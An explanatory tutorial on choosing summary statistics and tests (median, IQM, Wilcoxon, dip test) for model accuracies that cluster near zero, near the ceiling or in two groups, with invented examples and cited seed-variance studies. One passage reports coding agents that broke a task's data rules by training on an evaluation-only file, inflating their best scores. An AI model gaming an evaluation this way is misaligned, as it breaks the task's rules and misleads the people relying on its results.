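# Comparing Trained Models When Accuracies Are Far From Normal: Means, Medians, the Wilcoxon Signed-Rank Test and Cliff's Delta

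## What is being compared: variants, tasks, seeds and scores

In machine learning, comparing trained models means using their scores on a set of tests to decide whether one way of building a model works better than another. A typical study starts from a baseline, an existing model or training method, and changes one thing, such as the training data. The researchers then train again and run both versions on the same tests. They usually measure accuracy, the percentage of test questions that a model answers correctly. The standard methods for such comparisons work with averages, and many assume that the scores follow a bell curve. Accuracies often don't. A model that hasn't learned a skill scores at or near zero, and one that has may score near 100, so nearly all the results can lie close to one extreme or the other.

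Researchers with scores like these often use statistics that rely more on order than on averages. The usual ones are the median (the middle value of a sorted list), the Wilcoxon signed-rank test (which ranks gains and losses by size and compares the two) and Cliff's delta (which measures how much more often a score from one group beats a score from the other than loses to it). None is hard to compute, but interpreting them is harder because their meaning depends on how the table of scores was produced.

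### How a table of accuracies arises

The smallest piece of data is a mark on one item, meaning one question or problem. The model answers, and a grader, usually a program, gives 0 for a wrong answer or 1 for a right one. The model's accuracy on a task is the average of these marks over all the task's items. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, writes it as

accuracy = (1/N) × (A(x₁) + A(x₂) + … + A(x_N)),

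where N is the number of items and A(xᵢ) is the model's mark on item i. An accuracy of 62% is therefore already a summary. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a software library for comparing language models, stores an evaluation as a table with one row per answer, holding the item, the model and the score. Most papers print only the percentage at the bottom.

That percentage depends on which items happen to be in the test. HumanEval has 164 Python programming problems, and for a model that solves half of them, Wang puts the standard error at about 4 percentage points. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the accuracy the model would have on an endless supply of similar problems.

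Training is another source of randomness. A neural network usually starts from random weights and sees its training examples in random order, and a number called the seed determines both. Running the same recipe with a different seed generally produces a different model. Dietterich (1998) warned in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* that the trained network depends heavily on its random starting weights.

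A full table therefore has three dimensions: variants, tasks and seeds. A variant is any trained version of a model, including the baseline. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) filled in such a table for a single variant. They further trained RoBERTa-large, a language model, on each of 13 language tasks with five seeds per task, which makes 65 scores. A second variant would make it 130. They also tested the folk belief that seed 42 does better than others, and found no seed that won consistently. They cite a survey of 85 language-processing papers in which 24 had used one fixed seed.

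### The statistical vocabulary

A distribution describes how many values in a set fall in each range. The mean is the sum of the values divided by their number. The median is the middle value when the values are sorted, or the average of the middle two if the count is even. The accuracies 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 have a mean and median of 30. If the 50 becomes 100, the mean rises to 40 and the median stays at 30.

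The standard deviation measures spread. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. For 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 it is about 14, and for the list ending in 100 it is about 32. Many programs divide the sum of squares by one less than the number of values, which makes the result slightly larger. In the table from Zhou and colleagues, accuracy on a task that asks whether two questions mean the same thing averages 92, with a spread of 0.07 points across seeds. Accuracy on a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another averages 69.6, with a spread of 18.22. They label the column "variance", but their formula takes the square root, so it is a standard deviation.

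The normal distribution is the symmetrical bell curve. About 68% of its values lie within one standard deviation of the mean, and about 95% within two. Its mean and median are equal, and the handbook of the US standards agency NIST accepts the mean as the typical value for data of this shape. In lopsided data the mean and median differ. NIST drew 10,000 random numbers from a distribution with a long right tail and got a mean of 1.001 and a median of 0.684. Accuracies also cannot go below 0 or above 100. If a paper reports a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 45, a normal curve with those figures would put more than a quarter of the runs outside the possible range, so the real scores must have some other shape.

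Two sets of scores are paired when each score in one set has a natural partner in the other. Wang gives the example of student A scoring 50% on this year's exam and student B scoring 60% on last year's. B may have sat an easier exam. If both sat the same exam, the ten-point gap is much better evidence that B is the stronger student. Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, points out that a patient in a drug trial can usually take only one of the two drugs, while any number of models can answer the same question. Pairing removes the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends working from the difference on each question rather than from the two overall scores. Scores can also be paired by task, where the paired difference is the new variant's accuracy minus the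 baseline's accuracy on that task.

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, under a stated assumption, usually that there is no difference (the null hypothesis). Suppose two variants are equally good, so that each task on which they differ is a coin flip. Over ten such tasks there are 1,024 possible sequences of wins and losses, and in 22 of them one side wins nine or more. That is about 2% of the sequences, so a researcher who observed nine wins out of ten would report p ≈ 0.02. By convention, many fields call a result "significant" if its p-value is below 0.05. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), published by the American Statistical Association, lists common misreadings. A p-value of 0.02 does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 2% chance of being true, and a large p-value is not evidence that two variants are equal.

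A p-value also doesn't measure how big the difference is, so a separate effect size is needed. The simplest is the raw gap in percentage points. Others rescale the gap, such as Cohen's d, which divides the mean difference by the standard deviation. *Effect sizes for nonparametric tests* (Peres, 2025) gives a medical example of why a paper should report both the p-value and the effect size. A difference of 0.3 mmol/L in blood sugar between active and sedentary people has p = 0.278 with ten people per group, but the same difference becomes significant with larger groups.

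Small effects can also be statistically significant, as in an example from Williams. A graph neural network and a large language model each had to pick the natural sentence in 1,000 pairs that mixed Danish and English. The graph network alone was right on 198 pairs and the language model alone on 159, so the graph network's accuracy was 3.9 percentage points higher. The standard test gives p = 0.045. Cohen's g, the effect size, measures how far the graph network's share of these 357 pairs is from one half. Here it is 0.055, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff for a "small" effect.

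### Two invented examples

The numbers in both examples are made up. They are small enough to check by hand, and they have the awkward features that real accuracies often have.

Example 1 compares two variants, baseline A and new variant B, on twelve tasks, with one accuracy per variant per task. All figures are in percent, and the last column is the paired difference, B minus A.

| Task | Baseline A | Variant B | Difference |
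|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | +4 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| 6 | 5 | 11 | +6 |
| 7 | 10 | 62 | +52 |
| 8 | 71 | 73 | +2 |
| 9 | 83 | 80 | −3 |
| 10 | 88 | 95 | +7 |
| 11 | 92 | 97 | +5 |
| 12 | 96 | 88 | −8 |

The scores are paired because both variants are tested on the same tasks. Both fail completely on three tasks, and the gap between them is far larger on task 7 than on any other. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) has a real table of the same form, which compares two versions of a program that learns decision trees on 14 data sets. Its scores are on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking, and the differences between the versions range from −0.008 to +0.063. No data set there stands out the way task 7 does here.

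Example 2 has one task and ten independent training runs per variant, each with its own seed.

| Variant | Accuracy of the ten runs, in percent, sorted |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 94, 96, 97, 98 |
| New variant | 0, 1, 2, 4, 93, 95, 96, 97, 98, 99 |

These scores are unpaired. Each list is sorted from lowest to highest only for convenience, so the fifth baseline run has no special connection to the fifth run of the new variant. No run of either variant scored between 4% and 93%. Real runs can split in the same way. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 80 copies of a small language model that differed only in their random numbers. On a multiple-choice test, some copies stayed near 0% while others reached 25% or more.

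### Three questions behind "which is better?"

Williams complains that only one of five recently reviewed papers compared its models satisfactorily. The first step on Williams's checklist is to decide which question the experiment is meant to answer, which requires no statistics. Williams reduces Dietterich's longer list of such questions to three.

One question is which trained model is better on this task, given that neither will be trained again. Dietterich imagines a company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells and wants to build in the most accurate classifier it can find. The only randomness that matters here comes from which items are in the test, because the instrument will classify different blood cells next month. Answering this question requires both models' marks on the same items, as in the Danish-English comparison. Neither invented example includes these marks,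 so each shows only the raw gap between two accuracies.

Another question is which training recipe is better on this task. Dietterich's example is an e-mail program that learns to filter junk from each user's own messages. The seller ships the learning method, which will produce a different filter for every customer. Anyone who proposes a new training method is in the seller's position, and *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (2024) makes the same point about researchers who develop new algorithms. For them, a single trained model per recipe is weak evidence, however many items it answers. *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions* (2018) illustrates that the second model from recipe A may be significantly better than the third model from recipe B and still be worse than B's first and second. In Example 2, someone who trained each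 variant once could easily draw a baseline run at 97% and a new run at 1%, test the two on thousands of items, and get a tiny p-value in favour of the baseline. That conclusion would be correct for those two models, but it would be very weak evidence about the recipes.

Ten seeds per variant are the right kind of data for the recipe question, but Williams also treats the training set as a source of chance, since another sample of training data would have produced different models. If all twenty runs in Example 2 share one training set, they measure the variation between runs but not the variation between training sets, so they support a claim about the two recipes only on that training set.

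The remaining question is which recipe is better across tasks. Here the tasks are the sample, and the aim is to predict the result on an untried task. Example 1 has this form, as does the experiment behind the Danish-English figures, which covered eleven language pairs. The Danish-English result alone would have suggested that the graph network was better, but it was ahead on only four of the eleven pairs and lost clearly on Turkish-English. Williams's model for predicting a new language pair did not support a conclusion that either program would be better, or that they would be practically equal.

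Statisticians distinguish these questions by which factors are fixed and which are random. The variant is fixed in all of them, because the experimenter wants to know about the particular variants chosen. The random factor is whatever would be drawn afresh if the experiment were repeated: new items for the trained models, new training runs for the recipe on one task, and new tasks for the recipe in general. Evidence about one of these does not automatically carry over to another. The +52 on task 7 of Example 1 might come from the better recipe or from one lucky run, and we can't tell which from a single accuracy per variant. Dietterich saw this weakness in tests across several domains, which treat each score as reliable. To address it, Demšar requires enough experiments per score to make it reliable.

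The sample size reported with a p-value usually shows what a test compares. A sample size in the hundreds or thousands is nearly always the number of items, so the test compares two particular trained models, even if the abstract makes claims about the method. A sample size of five or ten on a single task is the number of seeds. For a comparison across tasks, Demšar insists that the sample size is the number of data sets, which can be as small as five and is usually well below 30. If a paper tests thirteen tasks with five seeds each and reports a sample size of 65, it has counted task-seed pairs, which is not the right sample size for any of these comparisons.

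## Why accuracies pile up at zero, at the ceiling or in two groups

In both invented examples, hardly any scores fall in the middle of the scale. Real accuracies take this shape for several reasons, and a researcher needs to know which one applies. If the scores for a single task split into two groups across seeds, the training recipe works only some of the time, whereas a split across tasks may just mean that some tasks are too hard for either variant.

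### Some runs learn the skill and others don't

Zhao and colleagues have the most direct evidence on seeds, because they trained far more copies of each model than researchers normally do. In part of their work, they trained small Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, from scratch on two toy tasks. One was adding long numbers, and the other was counting from one number up to another. They tested the models on longer examples than those used in training. Training lengths went up to 35 for addition and 30 for counting, while the test lengths were 40 and 60. At every network size, they trained 200 copies on addition and 250 on counting, varying only the seed.

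The smallest addition networks all failed the longer test. A group of highly successful runs appeared quite suddenly at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer when the researchers varied the width instead, while other runs of the same size still failed. Beyond that size, the share of runs above 20% accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs grew gradually, but the most common score jumped. Zhao and colleagues think this explains why language models sometimes seem to gain an ability all at once as they get bigger. Researchers usually train one model per size, and a single run lands in one group or the other.

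On the counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose as the network got wider. Among the runs that scored at least 50%, accuracy rose throughout. The overall average fell at first because fewer runs succeeded.

Results on toy tasks may not carry over to language models, so the same researchers turned to MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions on which random guessing scores 25%. Training a language model from scratch 80 times takes too much compute, so they took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, and reset the weights of its last attention layer and output layer to random numbers. They then continued training it on a mix of news text and MMLU practice questions, 80 times for each mix. With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored near 0%. With 10%, the runs split into one cluster near 0% and another at 25% or above. With more than 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or higher. A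 model three times as large reliably reached that level with only 10%.

The models near 0% had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. Those in the upper cluster had, and some had also recovered part of the knowledge that the questions test. So the gap between the clusters mostly reflects whether a model learned the format, and a model at 26% may know very little. The set-up is artificial, since nobody normally erases a model's last layer. But in both the toy tasks and MMLU, the split appears when a skill is barely within the model's reach, and it can vanish when the model is larger or sees more relevant data.

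In a third experiment, models learned to turn English statements into questions, which requires moving a verb to the front. Every question in the training data fitted both the correct rule (move the main verb's auxiliary) and a wrong one (move the first auxiliary in the sentence). The test sentences distinguished the two, so a model that always followed the correct rule scored 100% and one that always followed the wrong rule scored 0%. Across 80 seeds, three-layer models formed a single cluster around 70%, while most six-layer models reached 100% and some went to 0%. The models that scored 0% had learned the wrong rule and applied it consistently.

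Earlier studies had already found large differences between seeds. Weber, Shekhar and Balasubramanian (2018), in *The Fine Line between Linguistic Generalization and Failure in Seq2Seq-Attention Models*, trained 50 copies of a network that rewrites one string of symbols as another, using training strings of 5 to 10 symbols. On new strings of that length, all 50 scored between 99.73% and 99.88%. On strings of 11 to 15 symbols, they scored anywhere from 0.15% to 97.60%. Weber and colleagues describe a wide spread and do not claim two clusters. The ranking of the seeds also depended on the test. The run that scored 97.60% on long strings scored only 45.70% on strings with repeated symbols, the lowest of all 50.

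Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, reported a "distinct bimodal distribution". They trained image models to judge whether two objects in a picture were the same, using five seeds per model. For the two models that did best on unfamiliar kinds of picture, most seeds did well, but one of the five seeds for one model and two of the five for the other did far worse on all three unfamiliar picture sets. All five runs of a model began from the same pretrained weights, so only the order of the training examples differed. Five runs are too few to establish the shape of a distribution, but a gap that recurs on three test sets is hard to dismiss. The main table gives only the median of the five seeds, and the poor runs appear only in a footnote and the appendix.

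### What the scoring contributes

Exact-match scoring gives a mark only if the entire answer is right, which pushes scores towards the extremes. If a model gets each digit of a 40-digit answer right with the same probability, independently of the others, the chance of a fully correct answer is that probability raised to the 40th power. At 90% per digit the exact-match accuracy is about 1%, at 99% it is 67%, and at 99.9% it is 96%. A modest difference in per-digit accuracy can therefore put one run near zero and another near the ceiling.

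Some researchers had argued that sudden jumps in ability are mostly an artefact of this kind of scoring. Zhao and colleagues tested this by replacing accuracy with loss, a penalty that has no pass mark and grows as the model gives the correct next piece of text a lower probability. For each addition problem they took the loss on the worst-predicted piece of the answer, then averaged over problems. The runs still fell into clusters. On MMLU with the 10% mix, the distribution of loss also had more than one peak, and Hartigan's dip test (explained below) gave p < 0.001. Loss also separated clusters among the weakest models, which accuracy had lumped together near zero. The loss on the training data as a whole, by contrast, formed one smooth peak across 80 seeds, so the runs differed on the particular skill and hardly at all in general quality. Scoring by accuracy therefore did not create the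 split in these experiments.

Failed runs pile up at zero only if guessing earns no marks. On a test with two possible answers, they pile up near 50% instead. Tartaglini and colleagues found that some of their models, after training on photographs or coloured shapes, had a median accuracy of 50.0% on squiggly outlines. Counting zeros would miss those failures. Random guessing would score about 25% on MMLU, so a model near 0% is well below chance and is probably giving answers that the grader cannot parse. The researcher should look at the raw output before drawing conclusions about the model's knowledge.

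Scores also bunch up near 100% because they can't go any higher. The 50 networks of Weber and colleagues scored within 0.15 points of each other on the easy test, but their scores ranged over almost 98 points on the hard one. A variant that starts at 96%, as baseline A does on task 12 of Example 1, can gain at most 4 points but lose up to 96.

The choice of measure can matter as much as the difficulty of the test. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks to read handwritten digits. Their accuracies averaged 99.468%, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. For each of 100 test images, the researchers then used a program to try to prove that no change to the pixels below a set size would alter the network's answer. The share of images with such a proof averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9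 points. Part of this contrast arises because Le and Cao stopped each training run once its accuracy reached 99.4%. Still, runs with nearly identical accuracy can differ widely on another measure.

### Some tasks are too hard and others too easy

Accuracies across tasks can fall into two groups even if training is perfectly stable. Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, ran one unchanged coding agent, a language model that edits software and runs commands, eight times on each of 128 programming tasks. The agent failed all eight runs on 83 tasks and solved 10 tasks in all eight. The other 35 had mixed results.

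These counts could not have arisen if all the tasks had been equally difficult. The agent succeeded in 200 of the 1,024 runs, or 19.5%. If every task had offered a 19.5% chance per run, about 22 tasks would have gone unsolved in all eight runs, and almost certainly none would have been solved in all eight. A task that the agent never solved may still be solvable, since an agent with a 10% chance of success per run has a 43% chance of failing all eight.

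Pass rates on individual questions pile up in the same way. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) asked each model the same murder-mystery questions 20 times. The pass rates per question concentrated near 0% and 100% because the models mostly gave the same answer each time, right or wrong. Each story has two suspects, so a model that tossed a coin would be right about ten times out of 20 on nearly every story.

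In Example 1, both variants score zero on tasks 1 to 3 and above 70% on tasks 8 to 12, most likely because the tasks differ in difficulty. This pattern is weak evidence about which variant is better. The variants are in different groups only on task 7, and that difference may be luck because each variant has only one run on it.

### When hundreds of seeds form one peak

Many accuracies cluster around a single peak. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained an image classifier with 500 seeds on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The accuracies ranged from 90.14% to 91.41%, with a mean of 90.70% and a standard deviation of 0.20 points, and their histogram had one narrow peak. With a shorter training schedule and 10,000 seeds, every run finished between 89.01% and 90.83%. Picard was concerned that a lucky seed can look like a publishable improvement,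 but none of these runs collapsed.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, explains why a single peak is normal here. Jordan trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 with the same settings and found that, after full training, their errors on different images were almost independent. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one particular image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two were unrelated, 0.362 × 0.607 = 21.97% of the networks should get both right, and 21.83% did. Under independence, the standard deviation of accuracy between runs is

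√(ε₁(1 − ε₁) + ε₂(1 − ε₂) + … + ε_N(1 − ε_N)) / N,

where N is the number of images and εᵢ is the share of networks that get image i wrong. The formula predicts 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. A total of thousands of small, unrelated contributions follows a bell curve closely.

Accuracies fall into two groups when one factor, such as whether the model has learned the answer format, decides many items together. Suppose a run has a 50% chance of getting each of 1,000 items right. If the items are independent, the standard deviation of accuracy between runs is 1.6 percentage points. If each run gets either all of the items right or all of them wrong, the standard deviation is 50 points.

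Jordan also found two cases in which the single peak is less reliable. The first was further training of BERT-large, a language model. Over 1,000 repetitions, its test accuracy varied by more than 15 points, with a standard deviation of 2.24 points, against 0.80 for the smaller BERT-base. The second was test data that differs from the training data. After Jordan removed the noise that comes from having a limited number of test images, a classifier trained on photographs had a standard deviation between runs of 0.034 points on similar photographs and 0.257 on sketches. Both figures are small, and neither is evidence of two clusters. But the string-rewriting, same-different and addition experiments also tested models on material unlike their training data, and their accuracies had a very large spread. An average is therefore most suspect when the test differs from the training data, when training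 is unstable, or when the model is only just capable of the task.

### How to inspect a set of accuracies

The first step is to plot every score as a separate dot on a scale from 0 to 100, with one row per variant and a line at the chance level. Seeds and tasks need separate plots, since mixing them makes it impossible to tell unstable training from uneven difficulty. The usual summary charts work badly here. For the baseline of Example 2, the bar in a bar chart would end at the mean, 39.4%, where there are no runs. A box plot would have a box from 1% to 96%, although no run scored between 3% and 94%. Smoothed curves are risky too, because with ten runs their shape depends heavily on how much smoothing the researcher chose, and they often extend below 0% or above 100%.

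The next step is to count the scores at exactly zero, at the chance level and at the ceiling. In Example 1 the baseline has four zeros and variant B has three. A count of zeros is hard to interpret without the number of test questions, because a model whose long-run accuracy is 5% will score zero on a 20-question test 36% of the time, but almost never on a 1,000-question test.

The next step is to sort the scores and find the largest gap between neighbours. It runs from 3% to 94% in the baseline of Example 2 and from 10% to 71% in the baseline of Example 1. Smaller gaps are weaker evidence of two groups than they seem, because ten scores drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 100 have a largest gap of about 26 points on average.

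If there is a gap, it helps to read some of the output from both sides of it. The low group may have a formatting problem, and the high group can also have a specific cause. In the 312 runs of *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026), coding agents worked to improve a program that predicts flight delays. Ten runs, including the seven with the highest scores, broke the task's data rules, for instance by training on a file meant only for evaluation. Excluding those ten lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695, where guessing would score 0.5.

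#### Hartigan's dip test

The dip test gives a p-value for the null hypothesis that the scores come from a distribution with a single peak. It starts from a staircase that rises by 1/n at each of the n sorted scores, so that its height F(x) is the share of scores at or below x. For a single-peaked distribution, the corresponding curve G(x) gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. With two groups, the staircase climbs steeply, stays flat across the gap and climbs steeply again, and no single-peaked curve can follow it closely. The dip is the largest vertical distance between the staircase and the best-fitting single-peaked curve:

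D = min over G of (max over x of |F(x) − G(x)|).

A program then computes the dip of each of many random samples of the same size from a uniform distribution. The p-value is the share of those samples whose dip is at least as large as D.

For two tight groups that are far apart, D is about half the share of runs in the smaller group. Suppose 60% of the runs are in the low group. The staircase stays at 0.6 across the gap and then rises to 1. A curve that is steepest in the low group cannot steepen again at the high group, so the closest such curve is D too high at the end of the gap and D too low where the staircase reaches 1. That means 0.6 + D = 1 − D, so D = 0.2.

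For both variants of Example 2, where the smaller group has four of the ten runs, D is about 0.19. The 5% cutoff for ten scores is about 0.14, so the test detects more than one peak. But a split this even is nearly ideal for the test. If only two of the ten runs had failed, D would be about 0.1, which is typical of ten random draws from a flat distribution. At a failure rate of one in five, the test needs more than 20 runs to be likely to detect the second group. It can never detect a single failed run, such as the seed that failed for one of Tartaglini and colleagues' models, because one outlier among n runs gives a dip of 1/(2n), the smallest value possible. Zhao and colleagues could rely on the dip test because they had 80 runs per condition.

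A large p-value is therefore no evidence of a single peak, and the dip test isn't worth running with three or five seeds. It also misses a pile of scores at zero with a thinning tail above it, because that distribution has only one peak, at the edge of the scale. If an evaluation has few items, many runs will have identical scores, which can register as separate peaks in the dip test.

#### Checking a published mean and standard deviation

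Papers often report only the mean and standard deviation. For scores between 0 and 100 with mean m, the standard deviation cannot exceed √(m(100 − m)), and it reaches that value only if every score is 0 or 100. The baseline of Example 2 has a mean of 39.4 and a standard deviation of 46.4, against a maximum of 48.9, so nearly all its runs must be at or near 0 or 100. For the long strings of Weber and colleagues, the mean was 32.1 and the standard deviation 20.6, against a maximum of 46.7, so the scores were widely spread but well short of a clean split between 0 and 100. Picard's standard deviation was 0.20, against a maximum of 29.

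Intermediate values can come from two groups of runs or from an even spread, and the individual scores are needed to tell which. The entailment task that Zhou and colleagues ran with five seeds had a mean of 69.6 and a standard deviation of 18.22. Three runs at 84.5% and two at 47.3% would give those figures, and so would five runs spaced evenly from 43.8% to 95.4%.

#### Plotting the differences

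If the scores are paired, the differences need their own plot, because their distribution can have a very different shape from that of the scores. In Example 1, both variants' scores fall into two groups, but subtraction cancels the difficulty of the tasks, and all twelve differences except task 7's lie between −8 and +7.

Subtraction doesn't always help this much. Spiesberger and colleagues report that their differences per question were heavy-tailed, with very large values much more common than under a bell curve. That happens when some questions go from almost always wrong to almost always right, or the reverse. Unstable training can also produce very large differences on whole tasks. Suppose that on every task each variant succeeds half of the time, independently of the other, and scores about 95% when it succeeds and 0% when it fails. With one run each, about half of the differences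 will be near zero, a quarter near +95 and a quarter near −95, even though the variants are equally good. A plot with these three groups is a reason to run more seeds before choosing a summary number or a test.

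## Choosing the summary number: mean, median, interquartile mean or success rate

Most papers reduce each variant's scores to one number. When the scores form two clusters, the choice of number can make the same improvement look several times larger or smaller. In Example 1, variant B leads baseline A by 5.5 points on the mean and by 29 points on the median.

| Summary of Example 1 | Baseline A | Variant B | Gap |
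|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 37.25 | 42.75 | +5.5 |
| Median | 7.5 | 36.5 | +29 |
| Median of the paired differences | | | +1.5 |
| Interquartile mean | 28.5 | 38.8 | +10.3 |
| Tasks above 50% | 5 of 12 | 6 of 12 | +1 |
| Mean accuracy on those tasks | 86.0 | 82.5 | −3.5 |

All of these figures are correct, but they answer different questions.

The mean estimates the model's average accuracy on tasks drawn at random from the same mix. Every point of accuracy on every task affects it, so it suits someone who will use the model on many such tasks and cares about the total number of right answers.

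With twelve tasks, the median is the average of the two middle scores, which are 5 and 10 for the baseline and 11 and 62 for variant B. These scores come from tasks 6 and 7 in both lists, so the 29-point gap between the medians is the average of those tasks' gains, 6 and 52 points. The other ten tasks affect the gap only by ranking above or below these two. Variant B's median of 36.5 also falls in a range where B has no scores.

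The median difference is the gain on the typical task. To find it, the researcher subtracts the two accuracies on each task, sorts the twelve differences and averages the middle two, which are +1 and +2. Papers sometimes use "median improvement" for either this figure or the difference of medians, and here one is 19 times the other. Means don't have this problem, because the difference of two means equals the mean of the paired differences. If a paper prints the accuracy for each task, a reader can work out which figure it reports.

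The interquartile mean (IQM) is the average of the middle half of the scores. With twelve scores, this means dropping the lowest three and the highest three and averaging the other six. In this example, both variants keep tasks 4 to 9, so the gap between their IQMs is the average difference on those six tasks.

The success rate is the share of tasks above a threshold, here 50%, and it measures how often a variant works at all. The mean accuracy on the successful tasks complements it by measuring how well the variant does when it works. In Example 1 this mean falls from 86.0 for the baseline A to 82.5 for B, although B has one more success. The drop comes from that extra success, task 7, where A's 10% counts as a failure and is left out of its mean, while B's 62% is included and lowers B's mean. On the five tasks where A succeeded, B averages 86.6, slightly above A. A mean over successes is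 therefore misleading without the number of successes next to it, and it is fairest on tasks where both variants succeeded.

Variant B gains 66 points in total over the twelve tasks, and 52 of them come from task 7. Without that task, the gap in means is 1.3 points, the gap in medians is 6, the gap in IQMs is 1.8, and each variant succeeds on five tasks. Only the median per-task difference changes little, from +1.5 to +1. Nearly all the evidence for B therefore comes from one pair of training runs.

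### The median as a majority vote

In Example 2, where the clusters are runs of a single task, the summaries disagree even more.

| Summary of Example 2 | Baseline | New variant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 39.4 | 58.5 | +19.1 |
| Median | 3 | 94 | +91 |
| Interquartile mean | 30.1 | 67.5 | +37.4 |
| Runs above 50% | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 | +2 |
| Mean accuracy of those runs | 96.3 | 96.3 | +0.1 |

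The last two rows describe the data best. The new variant succeeds somewhat more often, and its successful runs are no better than the baseline's. The mean combines the two facts:

mean = p × (mean of successes) + (1 − p) × (mean of failures),

where p is the success rate. For the baseline this is 0.4 × 96.25 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 39.4. A reader who knows roughly where the two clusters lie can use the formula backwards to recover the success rate from a published mean.

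Computing the IQM of ten runs requires a rounding decision, because a quarter of ten is two and a half. *KernelGenBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models write fast low-level code, averages over exactly the middle half of the distribution, so the third and eighth scores count at half weight. Software that drops only whole runs would remove two from each end and get 33.2 and 64.5, a gap of 31 points compared with 37 under the first definition. With few seeds, a paper should state which definition it uses.

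Two extra successes produce a 91-point gap between the medians because the scores form two clusters. The median is a success score if most runs succeed and a failure score if most fail, and the size of the majority hardly matters.

The vote is also unreliable when there are few voters. Suppose the true success rates are 0.4 for the baseline and 0.6 for the new variant, and a researcher trains five seeds of each. The baseline's median is high if at least three of its five runs succeed, which has probability

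10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.32.

For the new variant, the same calculation gives 0.68. The medians therefore show a gain of about 90 points with probability 0.68 × 0.68, or 47%, and a loss of about 90 points with probability 0.32 × 0.32, or 10%. In the remaining 43% of cases, the medians land in the same cluster and the variants look equal. The true difference in expected accuracy is about 19 points, but the difference between the medians is almost never close to that.

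More seeds make the direction of the gap between medians more reliable, but not its size. With 25 seeds per variant, the difference in medians is a 90-point gain 72% of the time and a 90-point loss 2% of the time. With enough seeds, it would be a 90-point gain every time, even if the true success rates were 0.49 and 0.51.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and use a median that hides failures. A recipe that fails one time in five has a high median in 94% of five-seed experiments, so it looks as good as a recipe that never fails. The best image model that Tartaglini and colleagues trained had one bad seed, but its medians on the three unfamiliar picture sets were still 97.7%, 99.1% and 96.7%.

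Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, report a real example of this. They retrained an AI agent that operates websites to click a particular search filter, which it had almost never done before. On new test screens, five training runs produced the right click 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of the time. The median is 76% and the mean is 53%. In an earlier draft, they had concluded from failed attempts that this kind of training could not teach the click. Based on the spread they measured between runs, they estimate that comparing single runs would get the sign of a true 7.7-point gain wrong between 33% and 44% of the time.

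The median is a better choice than the mean when the scores have one main cluster and a few extreme values. *Multi-Objective Evolutionary Design of Molecules with Enhanced Nonlinear Optical Properties* (2026) ran each of its search algorithms 20 times, and most runs found moderately good molecules while a few found exceptional ones. One exceptional run could raise the mean a lot but would leave the median where most of the runs are. Researchers often give this reason for using medians, and it is a good one for data of that shape, but it doesn't apply when 40% of the runs are in a second cluster.

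### The case against the mean and the median

The best-known criticism of both the mean and the median comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a high score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues studied how researchers compare such programs on old Atari video games. Scoring systems differ greatly between games, so the field rescales each score so that 0 is random play and 1 is the level of an average human. The researchers trained each of five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 games, then drew small sets of these runs to imitate typical papers, most of which used three to five runs.

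They object to the mean because a few games can dominate it. On a larger set of 55 games, two of the algorithms scored above 50 on *James Bond*. A score of 50 on one game adds about 0.9 to a mean over 55 games, nearly as much as playing every game at human level. The same pattern appears in *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (Ma, Nabati and colleagues, 2026), which reports a mean of 31.33 for its method over 56 games, with a median of 4.09 and an IQM of 4.98. The choice of summary number also affects rankings. Among the older algorithms in that comparison, R2D2 is ahead of PPO on the mean (6.31 against 4.47) but behind it on the median (1.32 against 1.73) and the IQM (1.55 against 1.90).

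Agarwal and colleagues have three complaints about the median, which in this field is usually the median over games of each game's average score. It ignores most of the data, so an algorithm's scores could drop to zero on nearly half the games without changing its median. It is noisy, and they estimate that a reliable median on the 26 games needs 50 to 100 runs per game. It is also biased when there are few runs, because the median of noisy averages differs on average from the median of the true averages. For one algorithm, the expected median with five runs differed from that with 100 runs by 0.03, more than a third of its 0.08 lead over a rival.

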